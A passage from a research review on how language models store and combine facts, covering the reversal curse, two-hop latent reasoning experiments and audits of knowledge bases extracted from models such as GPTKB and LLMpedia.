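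Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had probably stored two entries. The evidence is suggestive, but the forward and reverse patterns would differ somewhat even if they drew on a single record, because the models are about to produce "office" in one case and "Bush" in the other. The researchers also note that a nonlinear mapping could connect the two patterns.

### Masked diffusion models

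Masked diffusion models write text by filling in blanks over several steps. They train on text with random words hidden, so a single sentence can train them to predict either entity. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and several next-token models on facts stated in one direction. Each table cell gives accuracy in the trained direction, then in reverse.

| Training facts | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
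|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7% / 48.3% | 62.0% / 50.0% | 89.9% / 0.5% | 99.0% / 3.0% |
| Child to parent | 87.7% / 43.7% | 83.0% / 54.0% | 89.0% / 1.4% | 100% / 1.0% |
| T-REx (Wikidata relations) | 92.3% / 81.5% | 83.0% / 35.0% | 89.8% / 2.3% | 100% / 0.0% |

Many of these facts concern real people, so the models may have learned some of the answers before fine-tuning. A one-layer diffusion model trained from scratch on artificial pairs couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. On ten-token sequences it scored 43.1% in reverse, while a similar next-token model scored zero.

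Hiding words doesn't fully explain this, because filling the blank in "___ directed the office" is different from completing "the office's director was ___". In the one-layer analysis, the support for "Bush" is the attention paid to "office" multiplied by Y[Bush, office]. The blank's position affects the attention but not the stored number, so training on the first sentence also helps with the second. But Y[Bush, office] and Y[office, Bush] are separate numbers, so the diffusion model learns two links from one sentence rather than one link that works both ways.

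The benefit is also unreliable. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". The model answered 92.0% of "Who is A's parent?" questions correctly, compared with 46.7% for "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% for "Whose parent is B?" But it scored only 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which asks for the parent as the training text does, so rewording can lower accuracy as much as reversal. For companies and their chief executives, accuracy was 83.7% in the trained direction and below 1% in reverse. The researchers' remedy included reversed statements for 200 of the parent–child pairs, yet it raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" by only about three points.

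Editing experiments also suggest that a fact is stored separately for each direction. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that the internal pattern LLaDA uses to look up a fact combines the visible entity with the wording of the relation, and differs between the two directions. They therefore wrote each edit once for each direction. This raised accuracy on reverse questions about edited facts from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream. Published editing methods for next-token models gained less than three points.

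### Reversal without the reversed fact

Two experiments show that a next-token model can learn to reverse a fact without seeing it reversed. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 100 invented couples. For each fact, such as Alice's husband being Bob, they added two statements that contain no new information: "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on reversed questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about zero to about 50%.

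The method failed when the researchers replaced the first statement with "The name of Alice is Alice". The model also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token, but only 10% for names of three tokens.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found a similar dependence on names. They trained ordinary transformers on many facts in both directions and on facts about other entities in only one direction, then tested the unseen directions. When each entity had its own embedding, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always ranked first. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the entities had two-token names that shared first and last parts.

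The researchers suggest two reasons why a network may fail to reverse a fact. It may represent Bush differently when it reads his name than when it is about to predict it, and so fail to connect the two representations. When people share a name, an update about one may also disturb what the network stores about another. A redesigned network that predicts internal representations of entities instead of words did reverse facts, though less well when more entities shared each name. This design required the researchers to know where each entity's name ended in the text.

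### Absent, stored twice or hard to recall

When training text states a fact in only one order, the evidence best supports the view that an ordinary next-token model has no link from the second entity back to the first. If the link existed but was hard to recall, it should have raised the right name's probability at least slightly, and Berglund and colleagues found no sign of that. This result does not apply to facts that the model has seen in both orders.

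For those facts, the internal comparisons and the diffusion edits are evidence for a second entry. The experiments with single embeddings and added identity statements are evidence against a general rule, because those models answered in a direction for which the text had supplied no entry. A network can connect the two directions, but ordinary training on ordinary names doesn't seem to make it do so reliably.

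GPT-5's success on multiple-choice reverse questions doesn't show that recall is the problem, because a model that can see the options can check each one in the forward direction. Thinking also lets a model propose candidates and check them. Recall could still be the problem when a model has seen the reverse order only a few times.

Tests on famous entities rarely show whether a model stores a fact as a single link or learns each direction separately, because ordinary prose states such facts in both orders. An article may report that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space and later mention "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". Both kinds of model will then recall the fact from either entity.

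A rarely mentioned fact may never appear in one of the two orders. If one mention in 20 puts the entities in the less common order, a fact with 1,000 mentions has about 50 in that order, while a fact with ten mentions has a 60% chance of having none. It also matters which entity is famous, since many pages start with Tom Cruise and go on to his mother, but few start with her. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the problem persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens because some facts are rare. The problem may also partly explain why GPTKB sometimes lists a marriage under only one spouse.

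## Whether two stored facts can be combined without written reasoning

A model can combine two facts without reverse links if the training text states each fact in the direction the question follows. For example, to name the town where the author of "As We May Think" was born, the model has to get from the essay to Vannevar Bush, the bridge entity, and then from Bush to Everett.

To test whether a model can combine facts stored in its weights, researchers have to prevent it from writing out its reasoning before it answers. If it writes Bush's name as an intermediate step, a correct answer shows only that it can recall each fact separately.

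To answer without written reasoning, the network has to identify the author in an earlier layer than the one where it looks up his birthplace, because text passes through the layers in a fixed order. It can therefore give a wrong answer even when it has stored both facts.

### Shortcuts

A model can also answer correctly without combining the two facts. Biographies of Vannevar Bush mention both his essay "As We May Think" and his birthplace, Everett, so a model may link the essay directly to the town. Or it may guess a common answer.

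Researchers can drop questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in training. Because developers rarely publish their training data, researchers search large public text collections instead. After removing these questions and ones that were easy to guess, they found that the best models of 2024 combined two facts they knew in about 80% of cases when the entity linking the facts was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. One question linked by a year asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born.

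Some ability remained, but it depended heavily on the kind of bridge. No search of this sort can be complete, and a single missed document could supply the shortcut.

### Two invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided the problem by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as Russ being married to Hay and Hay being born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 30 wordings of each fact, with the two facts in each pair in separate documents. For 450 pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could practice combining the facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

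All four models learned the single facts and did well on the two-hop questions when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, they scored no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure assigned the correct city about the same low probability as a city taken from another test question. This failure is now known as the two-hop curse.

The models were in the same position as a model that learns about Bush's essay from one document and his birthplace from another. They could state either fact about Hay when asked, but showed no sign of having connected the two. The conditions were also easier than in real text, because every name was a single token and nobody had an alias.

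Balesni and colleagues tested two fixes on Llama 3 8B. They first trained the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, so that the model could look them up in the right order, but this didn't help. If order were the only obstacle, the original models would have scored around 50%, because randomly placed facts should be in the right order about half the time. They then added a training term that rewarded the network for representing Hay internally while it processed the question. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

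Three changes to the setup did produce correct answers:

- Both facts in one training document. Accuracy rose above chance, though unrelated text between the two facts could lower it. The researchers suspect that the model learned a direct link from Russ to Showing, since the city now came after his name in the same document. If so, it had learned a shortcut.
- Both facts in the prompt. Llama 3 8B could sometimes answer without any fine-tuning, even with ten other pairs mixed in. It didn't have to recall anything from its weights.
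- One invented fact and one natural fact. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. Over 17 sets of such facts, accuracy averaged about 20%, compared with about 65% when the question named the language or other real entity.

The last result is the best evidence that models can combine stored facts, because no document could have mentioned both Hassan-Virtanen and Scala's creator. The 20% includes some guessing, though. In nearly the same test, Shi (2026, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*) found that Llama 3 8B scored 8% before learning any of the invented facts and 17% afterwards.

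### Facts from ordinary training

Real-world facts can also give a fair test if the question combines facts that nobody would write about together. One example is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium?" The model has to recall that technetium is element 43 and then who won in 1943. Another type of question is about the motto of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is a particular person's age at death.

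Every type of question had many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason before answering. The table shows how two models did when they had to answer immediately. "Filler" means that the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, which gives the network more computation but no more information.

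| Model | Two-hop | Two-hop with filler | Three-hop | Three-hop with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models didn't always do better, as Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4. Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because users can't switch off its thinking. The tester wrote the start of its replies and counted any reply with visible reasoning as wrong, but Gemini may still have done a little hidden reasoning.

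These scores are hard to explain by shortcuts, so large models can evidently combine some facts that probably never appeared together in a training document. But the bridges were numbers, chemical elements, US states and winners of major prizes, which all appear in many documents. Familiarity seems to matter, since Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% with better-known facts, although Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. Neither result is strong evidence of how models handle bridges that appear on only a few web pages.

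Newer models can do more without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them reason in writing. GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and the length of question that models could answer at that rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The benchmarks include mathematics and coding, so the trend isn't specific to combining facts.

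OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to be well above that trend on multi-hop questions. In an informal test of 24 prompts, it did at least as well as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. One prompt asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor honored by Belgrade's airport. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts and Sol in 30%. When the prompt instead described Belgrade through the river that flows through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy dropped to 20% and Sol's to zero. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers more than once.

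### Practice at joining facts

Models combine some natural facts but not two invented ones, possibly because fine-tuning adds the invented facts in a short burst after the model has finished its main training.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, written in the style of Allen-Zhu and Li. Each person had five versions of their biography and was assigned a friend and an enemy. After fine-tuning on questions, the models answered about 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. So the failure isn't limited to facts that a model learns in fine-tuning.

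For some of the people, the researchers then added training text that combined two facts, such as a friend's birthday stated without naming the friend. Two-hop accuracy on these people rose as high as 76%, though none of them had appeared in the fine-tuning questions. For everyone else, it stayed at 1% to 2%, whatever form the added text took. When the only added text was the kind that named the friend, accuracy was 2% even for the people it described.

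The 76% may not reflect any joining of facts, because the added text had already stated combined facts about these people, and the models could have stored them as extra facts. Karmim and colleagues similarly conclude that the text creates "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic".

Their claim that larger models wouldn't do better, because size can't replace missing training examples, is doubtful. Their largest model had 774 million weights, and the ability to reason in two steps seems to appear only at much larger scales. In November 2026, Allen-Zhu reported a test in which the prompt gave three people's birth years and paired each with another person born in the same year. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, still didn't reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best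 reached about 50%, and only without background text in the prompt. A small model's failure to combine facts stored in its weights is therefore weak evidence about Gemini or Astra.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked more closely at what kind of practice matters. They trained an eight-layer network on 40,000 facts about entities with code names. They also used 95% of the facts in two-hop training examples, and showed the other 5% only as single facts. Then they tested the network on new combinations of the facts.

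| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also seen in combinations | Also seen in combinations | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Also seen in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Also seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

In the ordinary network, whether two facts could be combined depended on the second one. Suppose the network learns Bush's birthplace only as a single fact. When the prompt names Bush, the lower layers find Everett by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to pass it on as the answer. In the two-hop question, the lower layers are used to get from the essay to Bush, so the upper layers have to look up his birthplace, which they never learned to do for this fact.

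The internal measurements support this account. For single facts, a linear formula could predict the network's final vector almost perfectly from its vector at layer 5, which suggests that the upper layers did little more than pass on the answer. The formula fit much less well for two-hop questions.

If this is right, a network may have to learn a fact twice, once for direct questions and again for use as a second step, whereas a knowledge graph would store it once. Measurements of other models trained on invented facts also suggest this duplication, because learning to answer two-hop questions took about twice as much capacity as learning the single facts alone.

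Zhang and colleagues also found something closer to a graph. They replaced the network's vector for the bridge entity with its vector for the same entity from a different fact. Early in training, this made the network answer wrongly, but later it usually still answered correctly. It now represented an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, so the vector worked rather like a node. Even facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example eventually led to this shared vector. But the training data included about seven two-hop examples for every fact that could appear in one, and ordinary text is unlikely to combine facts about an obscure person that often.

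The looped network reused its four lower layers as its upper layers, so a fact it learned once was available for both steps. On sentences based on Wikidata, the looped network scored 79% and 66% in the two cases where the ordinary network had failed on code names. Looping could also help explain Astra's results, but Astra differs from earlier models in many other ways.

### A word to say and an entity to read

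In the experiments with one natural fact, models fail most of the time, even though the second fact should already be usable. Shi attributes these failures to how fine-tuning stores the first fact.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to learn that Lena Hart, an invented person, is now a citizen of Japan. Fine-tuning rewards it for producing the word "Japan" when asked about her citizenship, which it can do with changes that take effect near the output. But to answer who leads the country of which she is a citizen, the model needs to represent Japan in its middle layers at the end of the phrase "the country of which she is a citizen", where the second lookup begins. Shi found that the vector there was no closer to the new country after fine-tuning than before. Between 25% and 56% of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers named the intermediate entity, which in this example is Japan.

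A patching experiment tested whether the rest of the process still worked:

1. The original model reads a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and the researcher saves its vector at "Japan".
2. The fine-tuned model receives the two-hop question. At the end of the phrase that describes Hart's country, the saved vector replaces the model's own vector in one layer.
3. Nothing else changes, and the model completes its answer.

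On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy to about 55%, from 21% to 28% depending on the training method. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%. In a related test on the unedited model, inserting the right vector helped in the early and middle layers but not in late ones, which were too late for the second lookup. So the model could use the second fact once it had the right bridge.

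Shi then built this into training, with a method called LEGIBLE. It adds two terms to the usual loss on the new sentences:

L = L(text) + 3 × (L(read) + L(keep))

L(read) = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the network's vector at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's vector for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. Both come from the layer where the second lookup finishes using the bridge, which is layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5. L(read) shrinks as h becomes more similar to e. L(keep) penalizes changes to the vector for the same phrase about three other people.

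In each of the 213 test questions, the first fact was new and the second was one the model had learned in its original training. The last column gives the unedited model's accuracy on the same questions with the true first fact.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added terms | Model's own facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 63% | 52% |

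Accuracy depended on the form of the target. When Shi pulled the vector toward the pattern that makes the model output the word "Japan", accuracy was only 22% to 23%. On the benchmark from Balesni and colleagues, the added terms raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity.

The scoring was lenient because it accepted a correct answer anywhere in a short reply to either of two versions of the question. Under a stricter rule, Qwen2.5's scores fell from 30%, 71% and 54% to 15%, 50% and 35%, but their order stayed the same. As a side effect of the method, about a third of the model's correct answers about other subjects of the same relation became wrong, compared with more than half under ordinary fine-tuning.

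### What pretraining adds

The explanations from Shi and from Zhang and colleagues differ but are compatible. The model has probably used a natural fact as a second step many times in pretraining, because ordinary text is full of phrases such as "the capital of her home country". It has had little such practice with facts from fine-tuning. The model can also already recognize Scala from many contexts, whereas it has seen the name Hay in only one set of sentences. When one fact is natural, the main obstacle is getting from the new fact to a familiar entity. When both facts are invented, the model has also had little practice using the second fact as a second step, and the bridge entity is unfamiliar, which may be why accuracy falls to chance.

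The added loss term can't solve the second problem, because it relies on copying the original model's vector for the bridge, and the original model has no such vector for a person who wasn't in its training data.

However, pretraining doesn't guarantee that a model can use the facts it learns. The unedited models in the table failed about half of the questions based on facts they already knew. Shi collected 1,302 books and other works whose authors Qwen2.5 could name. When the model was about to name the author, a method that reads internal vectors as words found the name among the ten most likely words in 78% of cases. At the phrase "the person who wrote" the work, it did so in at most 0.1%. This comparison is limited evidence, because on this account the vector at the phrase should represent an entity rather than the next word to output. The better evidence is that inserting the author's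 vector at the phrase raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%.

Retraining the model on facts it already knew, with the added terms, also helped. On questions with a second step that the retraining hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered it to 57%. But retraining on 120 facts of one relation hardly improved the model's use of its other facts of that relation. It seems that a model can state a fact from pretraining and know plenty about both entities, yet not have the fact in a form it can use to get from one entity to the other.

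Training can connect facts from separate texts under favorable conditions. Small networks have found long paths through memorized graphs of code names, and models have worked out which city a code stands for from distances alone. But nobody seems to have shown that pretraining does this for little-known entities in ordinary prose. To test this convincingly, researchers would scatter invented facts through a large model's pretraining text. One document might say who wrote an invented essay, and another where that author was born, with no document naming both the essay and the town. The researchers would then ask for the town without letting the model write out any reasoning. To account for guessing, they would compare its accuracy with its accuracy on essays whose authors' birthplaces never appeared.

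They would also need to vary how often other documents mention the author, and whether those documents refer to the author by description, as in "the essay's author lived by the sea". If accuracy rose with further mentions of the author by name alone, pretraining would be building a representation of the author that can join facts from separate documents. If it rose only with the descriptions, the model would need training on that particular link, which it would never get for most of the long tail.

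## How accurate, complete and consistent an extracted knowledge base is

A model may be unable to combine two facts in a single pass, but once a crawl has recorded both, software can follow the link between them. The answer is then only as reliable as those facts. Most checks on extracted facts come from the Dresden group that built the GPTKB crawls, and many of the results are poor.

### Checking triples against the web

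The most detailed audit covers GPTKB v1.5, the crawl of GPT-4.1. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) took 100 triples and 100 entities from each layer of the crawl. A layer is all the entities the same number of steps from the starting point. For each triple, they searched the web for the subject and object together and gave the top five snippets to another model, Llama 3.1 70B, which labeled the triple true, plausible or false.

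About 75% of the triples were true and another 5.5% plausible. Accuracy stayed roughly level as the crawl moved outward, while a shrinking share of the entities appeared in Wikidata, averaging 43% per layer. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a strong sign that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into the long tail. That may be right, but a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points, which could hide a modest drop in accuracy. The model could also decline to answer about subjects it didn't know, which kept some of its worst answers out of the graph.

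Accuracy varied a little by subject, from 75.7% for locations to 67.5% for sports. Politics had the most false triples, 27.3%, and none classed as plausible, which the audit attributes to polarized political discourse. Small sample size is another possible explanation, since eight true triples and three false ones would give exactly these percentages.

The team also checked triples by hand until they had 50 that they couldn't verify as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong, though usually related to the subject. One triple lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he represented the 17th, in the nineteenth century. Nine had subjects that were ambiguous, very obscure or nonexistent, such as "John Stewart (British Army officer, died 1811)". The other nine had dubious relations, which probably came from the pipeline wrongly merging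 relation names rather than from GPT-4.1. In one, the television series *Connections* has the "method" tt0078588, which is its number in the film database IMDb.

Ghosh and colleagues contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because picking one of four options takes less knowledge than producing a fact. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the MMLU score only to (90.2 − 25) / 75, or about 87%, but that doesn't allow for educated guesses. The subject matter also differs, since only 0.2% of a sample of the crawl's entities fell under science. The crawl's prompt asks for long lists, which lead the model to state many facts beyond those it is surest of. A true triple can also count against the model if none of five web snippets confirms it.

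Figures for GPT-5.1 are much higher. In the 2026 crawl, Hu and colleagues found that human judges confirmed 94.5% of 200 triples, and a language model with web search confirmed 92.8% of 1,000. But these judges also saw a description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* reports that when the automatic judge saw the triples without descriptions, the share it called true fell to 80.0%, and the share it called false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. GPTKB v1.5 has no descriptions, so 80% is the fairer comparison with its 75%. Much of the apparent gain comes from the descriptions, which identify the subject of a triple, such as which John Stewart it is about. The remaining five-point difference is also uncertain, because the two audits used different judges.

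### Claims that nobody can confirm

The available evidence neither confirms nor contradicts many claims, which matters most for the articles in LLMpedia. *LLMPEDIA* takes a random sample of 1,000 articles that GPT-5-mini wrote in early 2026 and compares up to ten claims from each with Wikipedia's article on the same subject. Wikipedia had articles on 567 of the subjects. These articles supported 68.4% of the claims compared with them, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% undecided. The undecided share grew with distance from the seed article.

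| Steps from the seed | Subjects in Wikipedia | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

The paper is too generous in concluding that the model doesn't make more false claims further out, and that the evidence just doesn't cover what the model knows. Wikipedia rarely contradicts a detail it doesn't mention, so an invented fact about an obscure person would also count as unverifiable. On the random sample, the real accuracy could be anywhere between about 68% and 99%. The companion paper on *LLMPEDIA*'s website is more careful, and accepts that the evidence can't distinguish obscure knowledge from plausible invention.

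Some of the undecided claims are true. In GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims out of ten, and other websites supported five more. But the check can also miss errors. The crawl started from GPT-5-mini's article on Vannevar Bush, which wrongly gives his birthplace as Maine. The judge marked 70% of the claims sampled from that article as true, 30% as unverifiable and none as false, so either the sample left out the birthplace or the judge missed the error.

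### Marriages with one spouse

Checking whether a graph is consistent requires no outside evidence. If one person is listed as another's spouse, the link should also appear in the other direction. In GPTKB v1.5, sibling links appeared in both directions in 23% of cases and spouse links in 16%. None of the other 18 most frequent relations of this kind had a higher rate than sibling links.

Some of the gaps exist because the crawl stopped at a fixed depth, so the software ran no queries about some of the spouses. Names also cause problems, because about 112,000 subjects have links to separate entries for their own aliases. In more than 4,000 family links, a fictional character turns into a real person or the reverse. For example, the wife of Alexander Hamilton in the play *Hamilton* later appears as a person rather than a character.

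Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the crawl had simply missed the links by asking GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 spouse statements. It gave the right name for 9%, returned nothing for 13% and made up an answer for the rest. More thorough crawling would therefore have recovered few of the links.

The audit's test shows that GPT-4.1 often can't name one spouse when given the other, as the reversal curse would predict. This is a narrower finding than the audit's conclusion that the model can't judge whether a relation is symmetric. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the logic isn't the obstacle. The 100 cases were also a hard sample, since the reverse fact was already missing from the graph in every one. A quarter of the graph's triples are unconfirmed, so some of the marriages tested may not be real.

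A database could fill the gaps by automatically adding the reverse of every spouse link. This would make the graph more consistent than the model it came from, but it would also record every false marriage in both directions.

### Running the same crawl again

Each large GPTKB build comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much of it a second run would reproduce. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated crawls on topics small enough to exhaust. They ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times each on ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and Germany's DAX 40 stock index, with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, set to zero. All 30 runs ended on their own.

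The size of the graph was fairly stable across runs, at about 1,670 entities for Babylon, give or take 200, but its contents varied more. The researchers compared pairs of runs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of entities found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the sitcom and 0.51 for the stock index. For two lists of equal length, a score of 0.33 means that about half of each list appears in the other.

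They describe the extracted knowledge as "consistent but variably expressed". The Babylon figures don't really support this, because the runs differ mostly in which entities come up at all. Counting nearly identical names as matches raises the overlap between runs only to 58%. In one comparison, 1,060 entities appeared in the first run but not the second, and only 152 of them had a close match in the second run under another name.

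A crawl that misses one fact also misses everything that fact would have led to, so small omissions grow. Hammurabi's record ranged from 14 to 40 triples across runs, and the longest version contained every triple in the shortest. The Celestial Bull, a creature from Mesopotamian myth, had the same seven triples in two runs and none in the other eight. GPT-4.1-mini didn't lose and regain this knowledge between runs, so a fact's absence from one crawl is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

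The researchers then varied the Babylon crawl in other ways.

| What they varied | Average entities | Jaccard similarity | Entities with a close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting entity | 1,683 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Temperature raised to 1 | 1,706 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Language, translated into English | 3,896 | 0.06 | 28% |
| Model, finished crawls only | 1,122 | 0.27 | 50% |

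Changing the starting entity or the temperature affected the results little more than rerunning the crawl did. Changing the language affected them a great deal, though translation errors exaggerate the difference. The Turkish crawl found 412 entities, while the Italian crawl had found 11,759 when the researchers stopped it after 96 hours.

The Italian, German and French crawls did not end. They kept producing longer names for things they already had, so that "the government of Elam" led to "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Among the other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B finished in about an hour. Llama 4 Scout had reached 440,000 entities after 96 hours, some of which were made-up Wikidata numbers, and DeepSeek-R1 had reached 190,000. The small European model Teuken 7B got stuck repeating a syllable in a king's name, and each repetition counted as a new entity.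 A crawl ends only if the model stops producing new names, so in an open crawl, one topic that keeps yielding them would keep the software running forever.

Combining runs makes the results more consistent. When the researchers kept only the entities that appeared in each of three runs, the share with a close match in another such set rose from 58% to 75%, but the sets shrank to between 564 and 689 entities. Popular entities were also more stable than obscure ones, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.51 for the most popular quarter and 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata.

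These repetitions affect how to interpret comparisons between models. Starting from Vannevar Bush, LLMpedia's crawls of GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had only 7.3% of their subjects in common after 120,000 articles each. *LLMPEDIA* attributes this low overlap to real differences in what the models know. Those differences probably explain some of it, but one model's crawls of a small topic share only half their entities, so the crawl itself must also play a part.

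### Precision and recall

An extracted graph can be accurate and still omit most facts. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski measured accuracy and completeness for 20 models in September and October 2026. They prompted each model to list all the facts it could for each of 500 entities, then compared the answers with the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Precision is the share of the model's triples that these texts support. Recall is the share of facts extracted from the texts that the model's triples cover.

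| Model | Triples per entity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45 | 64.0% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 84.4% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 88.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 55.1% | 24.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 77.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 4 | 92.8% | 8.9% |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference facts. The models may know more than this suggests, because some of the reference facts are noisy or off-topic, and the judge sometimes required a nearly word-for-word match.

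Recall also depends on how readily a model answers. At its lowest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities, and its recall was 17.2%. At the highest setting, with the same weights, it returned nothing for only 15 and its recall rose to 30.6%, while precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. In a separate test by subject area, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect results from safety training.

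GPT-5.4 gave similar results at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Turning reasoning off seems to matter more. With the same prompt, precision fell from 84% to 71%, while recall hardly changed. The researchers caution against comparing absolute scores across these experiments, but the 13-point gap suggests that some reasoning helps the model leave out wrong facts.

The prompt also changes the balance between precision and recall. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, restricting the model to a list of standard relations raised precision from 71% to 84% but cut recall from about 25% to 12%. For Llama 4 Scout, switching to the two-step prompts from Cohen and colleagues' crawl raised recall from about 6% to 13% but lowered precision from 52% to 44%.

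An earlier run, in June 2026, compared entities by popularity, measured by their number of Wikidata statements.

| Model | Precision, under 20 statements | Precision, 50 or more | Recall, under 20 statements | Recall, 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% | 79.2% | 24.2% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.2% | 63.0% | 26.4% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.1% | 54.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |

GPT-5.4 mostly gave fewer facts about less popular entities, rather than making more mistakes. But even the least popular entities tested have Wikipedia articles of a reasonable length, so the results may not hold for more obscure ones.

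The researchers also made up 100 entities, including the Gulf of Varennes and the Helios Prize for Digital Arts, and asked the models for facts about them. The right response was an empty list, but GPT-5.4 produced facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

### Asking for more facts

The same study varied how many facts the prompt suggests per entity. Longer lists had a downside for DeepSeek V3.2. With the shortest list, it produced 11.3 triples at a precision of 0.686, so the reference texts support about 7.8 of them (11.3 × 0.686).

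| Facts suggested for popular entities | Triples returned | Precision | Supported | Not supported | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 11.3 | 68.6% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 19.6% |
| 33–66 | 38.5 | 55.0% | 21.1 | 17.3 | 28.0% |
| 100–200 | 56.1 | 49.4% | 27.7 | 28.4 | 27.2% |

Going from the first row to the second adds about 27 triples per entity, of which 13.4 (49%) have support. The next step adds another 17.7, of which only 6.6 (37%) have support. The last entries in a long list are therefore less accurate than its average precision suggests. Recall also stops rising, so the final supported triples mostly repeat facts already on the list or state facts outside the reference collection.

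The number of facts suggested in the prompt had less effect on GPT-5.4. Raising it from 33–66 to 100–200 increased the model's output only from 24 to 26 triples per entity, and precision stayed at about 72%. For both models, the middle setting gave the best balance of precision and recall. That setting is lower than the one in the standard GPTKB prompt.

### Well-connected entities and their neighbors

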